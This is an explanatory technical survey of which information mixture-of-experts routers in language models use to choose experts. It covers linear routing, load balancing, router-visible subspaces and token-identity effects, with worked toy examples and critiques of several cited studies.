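# What Information Mixture-of-Experts Routers Read When Choosing Experts

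## How a mixture-of-experts layer chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token (a word or a fragment of a word). A small component called the router, or gating network, picks the experts for each token in every layer. This design lets a model grow without a matching increase in computation. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). The design has since become the norm. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all MoEs.

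Researchers disagree about what information determines the router's choice. The router multiplies the model's internal state for a token by a single matrix, so it can use only the information in that state. The state contains information about the token's identity and position, the preceding text, and the text's language and subject. Several studies from 2024 found that the token's identity alone nearly determined which experts the router chose. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the surrounding text also changes the choice, especially in the middle layers.

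### One token through one layer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are public, is a convenient example. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions, and Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py*, a lightly modified copy of the model's code, shows the order of operations.

In the sentence "She sat on the river bank", the token "bank" has a fixed ID, one of 201,088 in the model's vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding turns that ID into a vector of 2,880 numbers. This initial vector would be the same in a sentence about money. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of the 24 layers then does the following.

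1. It takes a copy of the residual stream and normalises it: it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight.
2. Attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to "bank" and brings in a weighted mix of information from them, which is how "river" can affect the vector. In every other layer attention reaches back only 128 tokens.
3. The layer adds the result of attention to the residual stream.
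4. It normalises the updated stream in the same way. The result is the hidden state h, the only thing the router receives.
5. The router computes one score, or routing logit, per expert: sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. Here wᵢ is a learned vector of 2,880 numbers, one for each of the 32 experts, and bᵢ is a learned constant.
6. The router keeps the four highest scores and drops the other 28 experts (top-k routing, with k = 4).
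7. A softmax turns the four scores into positive weights that add up to one: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with the sum running over the four selected experts.
8. Each selected expert, a feed-forward network with its own parameters, processes the same h and returns a vector of 2,880 numbers.
9. The layer adds the weighted sum of the four outputs, Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), to the residual stream and passes it on.

Context enters only through attention to earlier tokens, so the router has no access to what follows "bank". Attention comes before the router in each layer, so even the first layer's router receives some context. Later routers also receive what earlier experts added to the residual stream. Each layer has its own router and experts, and expert 5 in one layer has no special relation to expert 5 in the next.

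If the four highest scores for "bank" are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the selected experts get weights of about 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10. If the fifth score is 0.4, the fourth expert has a routing margin of 0.1, the gap between the fourth and fifth scores. A change in the text that raises the fifth score by slightly more than 0.1 replaces the fourth expert with the fifth, but this affects only about a tenth of the layer's weighted sum. Counting changed experts can therefore make a tiny change in the state look large.

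Other models vary step 7. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the softmax to the scores of all its experts and then discards the weights of the unselected ones, according to the formula in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). The remaining weights add up to less than one. A softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this variation doesn't change which experts the router selects.

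### Why people expected subject specialists

The mixture-of-experts approach goes back to "Adaptive mixtures of local experts", a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. In early systems of this kind, each expert handled one region of the input space and a gating function sent each input to the most relevant expert, according to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025). In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues made the approach practical for large networks. Their router added random noise to the experts' scores, and only the k experts with the highest scores were run. By 2020, Google's translation model GShard, which routed each token separately, had 600 billion parameters. The older idea that experts divide the input space by region has persisted along with the name, and Zhang and colleagues still describe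 experts that can specialise in "a certain domain, linguistic pattern, or modality".

The expectation that experts specialise by subject also has an argument behind it, which *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) sets out. If each expert learns to handle part of the data or part of the computation, a few experts can supply everything a token needs, and little is lost by leaving the rest idle. This supports some division of labour, but not specifically one expert for medicine and another for mathematics. Experts could equally divide the work by punctuation mark or verb ending, and ordinary training doesn't specify subjects. When Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in mathematics, biology and philosophy inside Mixtral, they were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic.

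### Load balancing, shared experts and upcycling

Training adjusts the router and the experts together, which can cause an imbalance early on. An expert that gets more tokens improves faster and then attracts still more. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without correcting for this, its first MoE layer sent every token to one expert. A second expert later came into use, but most of the others took up memory without being used.

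The usual remedy is load balancing, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

L = N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a training batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router's softmax assigns to that expert. With one expert per token, the load-balancing term L equals 1 if the load is perfectly even and N if one expert receives every token. For OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues multiplied L by 0.01 and added it to the prediction loss. In their comparison, the model trained with this term predicted text better than the one trained without it after only a few billion tokens.

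Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that forcing the router to use experts roughly equally may stop them from specialising in particular kinds of data. Lasy and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If a batch contains text on only a few subjects, the router has to spread tokens from one subject across many experts to use them evenly. OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which must span many subjects, so this effect should be weak there unless the training code computes the balance on smaller slices.

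All the models discussed here use token choice, in which the router sends each token to its k highest-scoring experts. In the alternative, expert choice, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from the sequence. This guarantees that experts receive equal loads, but it makes a token's experts depend on the other tokens in the sequence, and it fits poorly with generating text one token at a time.

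Some models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. These are meant to absorb common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues compared routing each token to four of 32 experts with routing it to three of 31 plus one shared expert, and the shared version did slightly worse. They point out that sharing an expert cuts the number of possible expert combinations per layer from 35,960 to 4,495. Because a shared expert is always used, its use carries no information about the token.

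Upcycling builds an MoE from a trained dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. The developer copies the dense model's feed-forward network once for each expert, adds an untrained router, and continues training so that the copies can diverge. This saves computation at first, but in a test by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of what the original dense model had been trained on. Mixtral reportedly began as an upcycled model, but OLMoE did not. Experts that start as identical copies may divide the work differently from experts that start out random, which is one reason to be careful about applying findings from one model to another.

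### The models that recur

Five models appear again and again in routing research.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer (N) | Selected per token (k) | k/N | Possible selections per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 4.4 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 35,960 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | 1.4 trillion |
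| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (the first has no experts) | 64, plus 2 shared | 6 | 9.4% | 75 million |

Mixtral's routers can make few distinctions because each layer has only 28 possible pairs of experts, compared with 1.4 trillion possible sets per layer in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. A property that can't be detected from Mixtral's routing might still be detectable in a model with more possible sets.

### Three meanings of "the router reads X"

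Claims about what routers read tend to run together three different findings, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Some studies show that information about the input can be predicted from the routing. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, trained a small neural network to identify tokens from the expert selections of gpt-oss-20b. Given only one token's selections across all 24 layers, the network identified the exact token 63.1% of the time. The selections therefore carry information about the token, but this result does not establish whether the router responds to the token's identity or to other properties that together single it out.

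Other studies report that a property of the input correlates with the routing. For example, one expert may receive a larger share of the French text than of all text. These correlations usually concern one expert or one layer at a time, and many weak correlations can together give an accurate prediction. A correlation can also arise when the router doesn't respond to the property. A router that reacts only to the token ID would appear to have French experts, because French text contains different tokens from English text, but moving a token from an English sentence into a French one wouldn't change its routing.

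The strongest claim is that changing X changes the routing. Ye and colleagues argue that most earlier work did not establish this. The hidden state encodes language, grammar and meaning together, so it is unsurprising that routing, which is a function of the hidden state, correlates with those properties. An experimenter can test the causal claim by editing the text, for example by keeping a token and replacing the sentence before it. This keeps the model in its normal working range but usually alters several properties at once. The experimenter can instead remove the part of the hidden state that represents X and recompute the scores. This is more precise, but it depends on having found the right part and may produce a state that no real text would produce.

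A study that records only which experts are selected can also miss a causal effect. If X changes the scores by less than the routing margin, the selected experts stay the same.

### The measuring tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from internal states or from routing, then tested on text not used in training. Its accuracy means little without a baseline. If 90% of a sample is English, a probe that always predicts "English" scores 90%. Accuracy also depends on the classifier's power and on how much of the routing it receives, so a low score may reflect a weak probe rather than missing information.

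Expert overlap is the share of experts that two tokens or texts have in common. If each token selects k of N experts and the selections are random and even, the expected share is k/N, the figure in the table above. Uneven use raises it, because two unrelated tokens will often select the same popular experts. The chance level also depends on how overlap is defined. For Mixtral, it is 25% under the definition above. Jiang and colleagues instead measure how often neighbouring tokens have the same first choice, for which chance is 12.5%, and how often they share at least one of their two experts, for which chance is 1 − (6/8)(5/7), about 46%. An observed 50% would be double the chance level for the share of experts in common, but only slightly above it for having at least one in common.

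Entropy measures how varied the selections are, in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the frequency of each possible set of experts. A layer that always picked the same set would have zero entropy. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b can pick 35,960 different sets, so its maximum entropy is log₂ 35,960, or about 15 bits, which gives 363 bits over 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp measured each layer separately and got a total of 206 bits. Identifying one token in the vocabulary takes fewer than 18 bits, so the selections have ample capacity to do so, although the true total is lower than 206 because layers partly repeat one another.

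Mutual information measures how much knowing the routing reduces uncertainty about a property: I(X; R) = H(X) − H(X | R), where H(X | R) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the routing R is known. It is zero if the two are independent. It is one bit if half the texts are French, half are English, and the language can always be determined from the routing. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't be used to tell which variable influences the other. Small samples also inflate estimates of it, because two layers of gpt-oss-20b have over a billion possible pairs of selections, and chance coincidences among rare pairs look like dependence. Nuriyev and Kulp use their estimates of shared information between layers mainly for qualitative comparison.

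These measures need a property to test, and a researcher may not think of the right one. Features offer another way in. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as the presence of a medical term. Models represent more features than the state has dimensions, so single entries of the vector respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to untangle them. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, an encoder maps the state x to a longer list of feature strengths z and keeps only the s largest, and a decoder rebuilds the state from those few:

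z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc, s)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_pre to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and researchers name the feature by examining the texts where it is strongest.

An experimenter can then subtract one feature from the hidden state and see whether the router still picks the same experts, so sparse autoencoders can be used for causal tests as well as description. Lasy and colleagues use an approximation of this test to select the features that matter to an expert. Flaws in the dictionary affect the results. The reconstruction is never exact, and the router may respond to something it leaves out. A larger dictionary trained on the same model can also split one feature into several, so the number of features behind a routing decision depends partly on the dictionary size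 the researcher chose.

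## The router as a linear readout of the residual stream

If the learned constants bᵢ are zero, a single matrix product gives all of a router's scores:

s = Wh

The rows of W are the experts' vectors wᵢ, and the hidden state h has D entries. Expert i's score is large when h is long and points in roughly the same direction as wᵢ. The product is linear, so adding a vector d to h adds Wd to the scores, whatever h was. Anyone who has W can therefore work out which changes to h would alter the scores, without running the model.

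Linearity also restricts the choices a router can make. A row that gives a high score to one state must give a low score to the opposite state. If two hidden states lead to the same set of experts, every state on the straight line between them does too, because each selected expert outscores each unselected one at both ends. In *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a single dot product is too limited to express what an expert is suited to. In their smallest models, they compared the usual router with a design that scores each expert by the length of its internal response to the state, which can be large for two opposite states. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 31.2 to 30.0 with this design.

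### The router-visible and router-blind parts

Ye and colleagues use linearity to split the hidden state in two. The scores depend only on the part of h that lies in the row space of W, which is the set of all weighted sums of its rows. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions that span this space:

W = UΣVᵀ

Here V has r columns, where r is the rank of W. Each column is a direction in the space of hidden states, and Σ holds one positive number σ for each. The matrix P = VVᵀ projects a hidden state onto the row space, which gives the two parts:

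h_vis = Ph

h_blind = (I − P)h

The router-visible and router-blind parts are perpendicular and add up to h. The router-blind part is perpendicular to every row of W, so Wh_blind = 0 and the router-visible part alone produces the scores. Computing the split requires no training or data. Visible directions differ in how much they affect the scores. Moving the state one unit along a column of V changes the list of scores by a vector whose length is that column's singular value σ, so a direction with a tiny σ is visible but has little effect.

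The rank of W can't exceed the number of experts, which is far smaller than the number of entries in h. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts and a hidden state of 2,048 entries, so at most 128 of 2,048 directions can affect each router's scores. The limits for the six models Ye and colleagues studied are as follows.

| Model | Entries in h (D) | Experts (N) | Largest possible visible share of directions |
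|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% |

These percentages count directions. They don't measure how much of the state's length or information is visible, which depends on where the model places its features.

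A toy router with three experts and a four-dimensional state shows how the split works. Its rows are

w₁ = (2, 0, 0, 0)

w₂ = (0, 2, 0, 0)

w₃ = (1, 1, 0, 0)

For h = (3, 1, 5, 0), the scores are 6, 2 and 4. Every row has zeros in the third and fourth places, so the visible part is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5, 0). Changing the third coordinate from 5 to 500 does not change the scores. The rank is two, although there are three experts, because the third row is the average of the other two.

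A router could in principle use far fewer directions than there are experts. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on low-rank routing, describes a construction in which r directions are enough for 2ʳ experts. Each expert's row is a different pattern of plus and minus signs. When each token goes to one expert, the router picks the expert whose pattern matches the signs of the state's coordinates along the r directions. Seven directions would be enough to choose among 128 experts this way. But two experts whose patterns differ in one place get nearly equal scores whenever the coordinate there is close to zero.

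Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content". These names can mislead, because the selected experts process both parts. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, tested whether the experts use the visible part. In OLMoE, they held the selected experts and their weights fixed and removed the component along the router's direction from the experts' input, one layer at a time. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions taken from the same experts' weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase in the comparison. The visible part is therefore also content for the experts. The blind part is blind only to that layer's router, because the next layer has a different W.

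### Selection depends on score differences

Adding (1, 1, 0, 0) to the toy state raises every expert's score by 2, from 6, 2 and 4 to 8, 4 and 6. The direction is therefore visible in the scores, but adding it doesn't change the experts' ranking. Their softmax weights don't change either, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Expert i outscores expert j when (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h is positive, so selection depends only on the differences between rows. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) removes what all the rows have in common by subtracting the average row from each. In the toy router the average row is (1, 1, 0, 0), which leaves (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The scores become 2, −2 and 0. Of the two visible directions, only (1, −1, 0, 0) can affect which expert is chosen.

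At most N − 1 directions can affect selection among N experts. Labzin and colleagues found exactly that number in each of the four models they examined, which had between 16 and 64 experts; for OLMoE it was 63. When they computed the scores from those directions alone, every router selected the same experts as before. The visible part as Ye and colleagues define it is slightly too large, because it usually includes one direction that changes all scores by the same amount.

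How far the scores can move before the selection changes depends on the routing margin. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, it is

γ = s₍ₖ₎ − s₍ₖ₊₁₎

For the toy state and k = 1, the margin γ is 6 − 4 = 2. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set stays the same if every score moves by less than γ/2. Even in the worst case, where a selected expert's score falls by almost γ/2 and an unselected expert's score rises by almost γ/2, the selected expert still scores higher.

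Dividing γ/2 by the length of the longest centred row gives a safe distance for the hidden state, which in the toy case is 1/√2, or about 0.71. This bound is cautious, since the nearest point where the selection could change is 1.41 away, at (2, 2, 5, 0), where all three scores equal 4. The state could also move any distance along the third coordinate, or along (1, 1, 0, 0), without changing the selection. Knowing the size of a change in the hidden state is therefore little help in predicting its effect on routing unless one also knows its direction and the margin.

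### Normalisation, biases and balancing offsets

The guarantee that the blind part has no effect on routing applies to the hidden state after normalisation. Changing the blind part before normalisation can still affect routing, because increasing the magnitude of any entry raises the root mean square, which shrinks the other entries.

Suppose the toy residual stream before normalisation is (3, 1, 5, 0) and the learned normalisation weights are all one. The root mean square is 2.96, and the scores become 2.03, 0.68 and 1.35. If the third coordinate rises to 15, the root mean square rises to 7.67 and the scores fall to 0.78, 0.26 and 0.52. Normalisation has scaled all three scores by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, but the gaps between them are much smaller.

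Something like this happens in real models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes tokens with massive activations, which are a few extremely large entries in a token's vector. These tokens are typically "attention sinks", which receive a lot of attention from other tokens regardless of their meaning. After normalisation, the other entries in such a token's vector are much smaller than those of ordinary tokens.

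If the router has a bias, this rescaling can change the selection. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), a study of three open models, writes the router in this more general form, s = Wh + b. If the third toy expert has a bias of 0.5, it scores 1.85 in the first case and loses to the first expert's 2.03. In the second case it scores 1.02 and beats the first expert's 0.78, so a change in a blind coordinate of the residual stream has changed the winner. An experimenter who wants to alter only the blind part must therefore edit the state after normalisation or correct for the change in length.

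*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a method that balances load across experts by adding a bias to each expert's score. During training, the method lowers the bias for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The biases affect only which experts the router selects, and the original scores still determine the selected experts' weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses this method along with a balancing loss that prevents extreme imbalance within a single sequence, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

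An offset is the same for every token, so it can't add information about the input. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows that it also preserves the contrasts between inputs. If French tokens favour expert 1 over expert 2 by three points more than English tokens do, that difference remains after any offset. But an offset can change which expert is selected. An offset of 3 for the third toy expert changes the original scores to 6, 2 and 7, so the third expert is selected. With a large enough offset, it would be selected for every token, and the selection would carry no information about the input even though W had not changed.

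*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) found that in models trained further on text from a single domain, routing with offsets lost about half of its information, measured as mutual information. Removing the offsets after training recovered more than half of that loss. It also lowered perplexity on unseen text, which suggests that the experts worked better with selection based on W alone. On a corpus for annealing, a late phase of training, the offsets caused almost no loss. The single-domain loss makes sense because balancing the load there means spreading one kind of text evenly over all the experts. In models with offsets, a study that records only the selected experts may therefore underestimate how strongly W responds to the input.

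### Similar states get similar scores

A linear router can't give very different scores to two nearly identical states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) formalise this as a bound in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* and use it to argue that expert specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states. Their first proposition concerns two hidden states, hᵢ and hⱼ, whose scores differ by W(hᵢ − hⱼ). The simplest bound on that difference is the distance between the states times ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

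Wang and colleagues refine this bound by using the directions in which real hidden states vary most. They stack many hidden states into a matrix and take its singular value decomposition, which is a decomposition of the data, unlike the decomposition of W above. Let Π be the projection onto the top r of these data directions. Splitting the difference between the two states into the part inside these directions and the part outside them, then applying the triangle inequality, gives

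‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

If the hidden states vary little outside the top r directions, the last term is small, and states that are close within those directions must get similar scores. But states that are far apart can also have identical scores, such as the toy states (3, 1, 5, 0) and (3, 1, −50, 0).

To test the proposition, Wang and colleagues took 16 sequences of web text and compared all pairs of tokens at the middle layer of five pretrained models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar router scores in every model, while pairs with different hidden states had scores that ranged from similar to very different. The outliers from this pattern involved the first token of a sequence, which has massive activations. Wang and colleagues then compared whole sequences, 100 of web text and 100 of mathematics, by their average hidden states and by how often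 they used each expert. Sequences with similar average hidden states used the experts in similar proportions, and in some models dissimilar sequences sometimes did too.

The first half of this result follows directly from linearity. The second half is more informative, because it shows that real hidden states often differ in ways that barely affect the scores. The bound is a weak predictor of score differences. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences were far below it, and it was not much tighter than the simplest bound. Wang and colleagues also describe similar hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage. Their triangle contradicts the claim that they are necessary. Similar states are sufficient for similar scores but not for similar selections, because the router selects different experts for two almost identical states on either side of a tie.

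Their broader argument, that specialisation comes from the hidden states, gets some support from models whose routers are never trained. *Self-Routing* (2026), which takes the scores directly from chosen entries of the hidden state, cites a 2024 finding by Fan, Messmer and Jaggi that a fixed random matrix can replace the learned router. The rest of the model adapts its hidden states until the random matrix routes them effectively. Training can therefore move useful information into the directions a router reads, as well as adjusting which directions it reads.

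### Directions that all tokens share

The second proposition of Wang and colleagues concerns what load balancing does to W. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part of its own:

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where the ξᵢ average to zero. The shared part μ adds Wμ to every token's scores. If Wμ is higher for expert 1 than for the others, all tokens lean towards expert 1 and the load becomes uneven.

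Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average softmax output and an even 1/N for each expert. When the scores are small, the softmax gives expert i a probability of about (1/N)(1 + sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. Averaging over the tokens cancels the ξᵢ and leaves

L ≈ (1/N²) Σᵢ (wᵢ · μ − w̄ · μ)²

where w̄ is the average row. The loss is smallest when wᵢ · μ is the same for every expert, so that the shared part no longer affects the selection. In the toy router, a shared part along (1, 1, 0, 0) is harmless in this sense, while one along (1, −1, 0, 0) would send most tokens to one expert. The proof covers a router that learns only to balance its load. In ordinary training the prediction loss acts as well, so Wang and colleagues expect the router to weaken shared directions without ignoring them completely.

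Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss. Its hidden states become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 its router scores do not. The router responds only weakly to the strongest shared direction. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also trained with a balancing loss, responds less to the first shared direction than to the second or third. They found no such suppression in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were trained without this kind of loss.

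This contrast may be due to the balancing method, but the models differ in other ways too. The developers of Trinity Mini and Moonlight used Muon instead of AdamW as the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. Trinity Mini's hidden states also don't become more alike with depth, so its router has less of a shared direction to suppress. Moonlight at least has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

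In a better-controlled comparison, Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens each. One used offsets, and the other used a balancing loss and a penalty on large scores. They measured the cosine similarity between router rows, which is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. At three layers, the average similarity was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with offsets.

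The difference comes from the gradients. The prediction loss updates only the rows of the selected experts, and each update is a multiple of the token's hidden state h, so a row accumulates the states of the tokens its expert receives. The balancing loss depends on a softmax over all experts, so it adds some multiple of every token's h to every row. Hidden states at a layer don't average to zero, so all the rows can acquire the same average component.

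Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the balancing loss leaves the router with less signal for telling experts apart. Row similarity alone doesn't establish this. Adding (10, 10, 0, 0) to all three toy rows raises the cosine similarity between the first two from 0 to 0.98, but the scores become 46, 42 and 44, which differ by the same amounts as before. The second proposition, read literally, allows such rows, because it requires the response to the shared direction to be equal across experts, but not small. Evidence of a real loss of signal would be smaller score differences or less informative selections.

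Removing the shared part before routing accomplishes little in a linear router. Because W(h − μ) = Wh − Wμ, subtracting the average state only shifts each expert's score by a fixed amount. In *Beyond Magnitude*, Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) instead built a non-linear router that scores each expert by how much better it matches the current token than a running average of all tokens. In a model with 182 million active parameters, replacing the running average with a zero vector lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 42.2% to 41.1%. The balancing loss pushed the experts' projections slightly apart in this design, lowering their average cosine similarity from −0.004 to −0.026. The effect of balancing on the similarity between experts therefore seems to depend on the type of router.

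### Large activations and large router weights

Ye and colleagues also asked which entries of the hidden state most influence the scores. For each entry, they computed its mean absolute value over about 500,000 tokens and the mean absolute value, over all experts, of the router weights that multiply it. The two averages had a correlation of about 0.6 across the six models, so router weights tend to be larger where activations are larger. Among the layers they list, the correlation ranges from 0.11 in an early layer of GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in gpt-oss-20b it never exceeds 0.56.

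They interpret this as a strategy of amplifying signals that are already strong. A simpler explanation may be that each update to a router row is a multiple of the hidden state, so the weights on larger entries tend to get larger updates, although optimisers such as AdamW weaken this link by rescaling the updates. A large average value also doesn't make an entry informative. An entry that equals 100 for every token only adds a fixed amount to each expert's score.

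To test whether the large entries carry routing information, Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict the highest-scoring expert from the top 2% of entries by average size, about 40 of 2,048 in OLMoE. They report accuracies of 38 to 78%, though their detailed results include layers of GLM-4.5-Air as low as 31%. In those results, probes on a random 2% of entries scored between 1 and 6%. As more entries were included, accuracy rose quickly up to the top 2 to 5% and slowly after that.

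Ye and colleagues conclude from this that the large entries are "causally sufficient" to drive routing decisions. A probe can't show that, because it is a new classifier with its own weights and can exploit any correlation between the entries it receives and the ones it doesn't. In a counterexample from their own results, probes trained on the router-blind part predict the first expert at the same layer with about 67% accuracy, even though that part has no effect on the scores. The features in the blind part evidently occur together with features in the visible part.

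A test of sufficiency would keep the router's own weights, replace all the other entries with uninformative values and check whether the router still selects the same experts. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using the directions in which hidden states vary most instead of the largest entries. At the tenth layer of several models, they discarded the directions with the least variation and reran the router on 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. The first expert mostly stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens, even when they kept 1,200 of 2,048 directions. Some of these changes may be swaps among the selected experts, which would leave the set unchanged. Still, the result suggests that a few high-variance directions can largely determine the first choice, while the later choices depend on directions with much lower variance, a dependence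 that probes predicting only the first expert would not detect.

Labzin and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover the router's scores from either the N − 1 directions that affect selection or the same number of directions with the highest variation. In OLMoE, decoders using the directions that affect selection recovered 99.8% of the selected experts, and those using the high-variation directions recovered 66.9%. In a small Phi model, they recovered 98.9% and 40.5%, respectively. The high-variation directions do much better than chance (12.5% in both models) but omit a good deal of what determines the selection.

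Experiments with sparse autoencoder features also suggest that the information relevant to a routing choice is spread over many features. Lasy and colleagues predicted the routing of gpt-oss-20b from each token's strongest features, varying how many they used. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, an average over experts that is 1 for perfect prediction. At layer 20, the score was 0.28 with one feature per token, 0.62 with eight and 0.79 with all 128. At layer 16, it rose from 0.09 with one feature to 0.44 with all 128. These predictors are also probes, so they don't show which features the router uses.

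## Token identity as a predictor of the chosen experts

The simplest property a router could use to choose experts is the token's ID, which sets the starting value of the residual stream. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open MoE models and claimed in *OpenMoE* that routers use little else.

### OpenMoE's comparisons of texts and tokens

Xue and colleagues' main model has 24 layers, and every sixth layer contains experts. Each of these MoE layers sends a token to two of 32 experts and to one shared expert. They ran different kinds of text through the model and measured the share of tokens that went to each expert. Most of their plots show only the third MoE layer, and they report no significant differences between layers.

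The router distributed tokens from books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles among the experts in similar proportions, although expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more books. The proportions were also similar across four programming languages, but they varied more across human languages. In TED talks translated into 12 languages, tokens in both simplified and traditional Chinese went more often to experts 5 and 16, while those in Japanese and Korean went more often to expert 14. Among conversations about different tasks, those about mathematics differed noticeably from the rest.

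The clearest pattern was that individual tokens went mostly to the same few experts, whatever the context. This held for "ed", which can end "preferred" or "led", and for "an", which can be an article or the start of "another". Xue and colleagues call this context-independent specialisation and use it to explain their other results. Different languages use different experts because they contain different tokens. Expert 21 is used often for code and mathematics because it processes many "=" and newline tokens, which are common in both. Experts also receive groups of related words. The ten most frequent tokens for expert 30 include "have", "has" and "had", and those for expert 31 include "can", "will" and "would".

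The evidence supports a strong tendency for a token to go to particular experts, but not the claim by Xue and colleagues that a token always goes to the same expert, whatever the context. In their lists of the top ten tokens for each expert, "ed" appears under experts 28, 30 and 31. A single occurrence can go to only two experts, so different occurrences of "ed" must go to different pairs. The newline is on the lists of most of the 32 experts, perhaps because it is so common that a small share of its occurrences is enough to earn a place. A plot for "ed" averages over every sentence in which it occurs, so it shows which experts the token tends to go to but not what decides among them.

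Xue and colleagues looked beyond a few chosen tokens and measured how unevenly each token ID is spread over the experts. They left out tokens with 128 or fewer occurrences because rare tokens always look specialised. Routing was fairly uneven for most of the remaining tokens, and more uneven for token IDs than for positions in the text. This supports the view that the token matters more than its position, but the analysis didn't compare the token's influence with that of the surrounding text's meaning.

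Their claim that vocabulary explains domain preferences is plausible but needs a control, because code and prose differ in more than their tokens. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ran such a control on the neurons inside experts. It compared the neurons that matter for 18 groups of text, first on all tokens and then only on tokens that occur in every group. Vocabulary explained part of the pattern, but domain-specific neurons remained. Only 6 to 11 token types passed the filter, covering 9 to 16% of token positions, so the result may not hold for rarer words.

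### Why Mixtral looked different

Xue and colleagues repeated the token plots on two other models. DeepSeek-MoE, which was trained from scratch, showed the same strong preferences, but Mixtral did not. The researchers suggest this is because Mixtral was upcycled from a dense model. Its nearly identical experts would have had less room to specialise, and the dense model had already learned to represent the meaning of text, which would have given the new router more useful information than the token ID.

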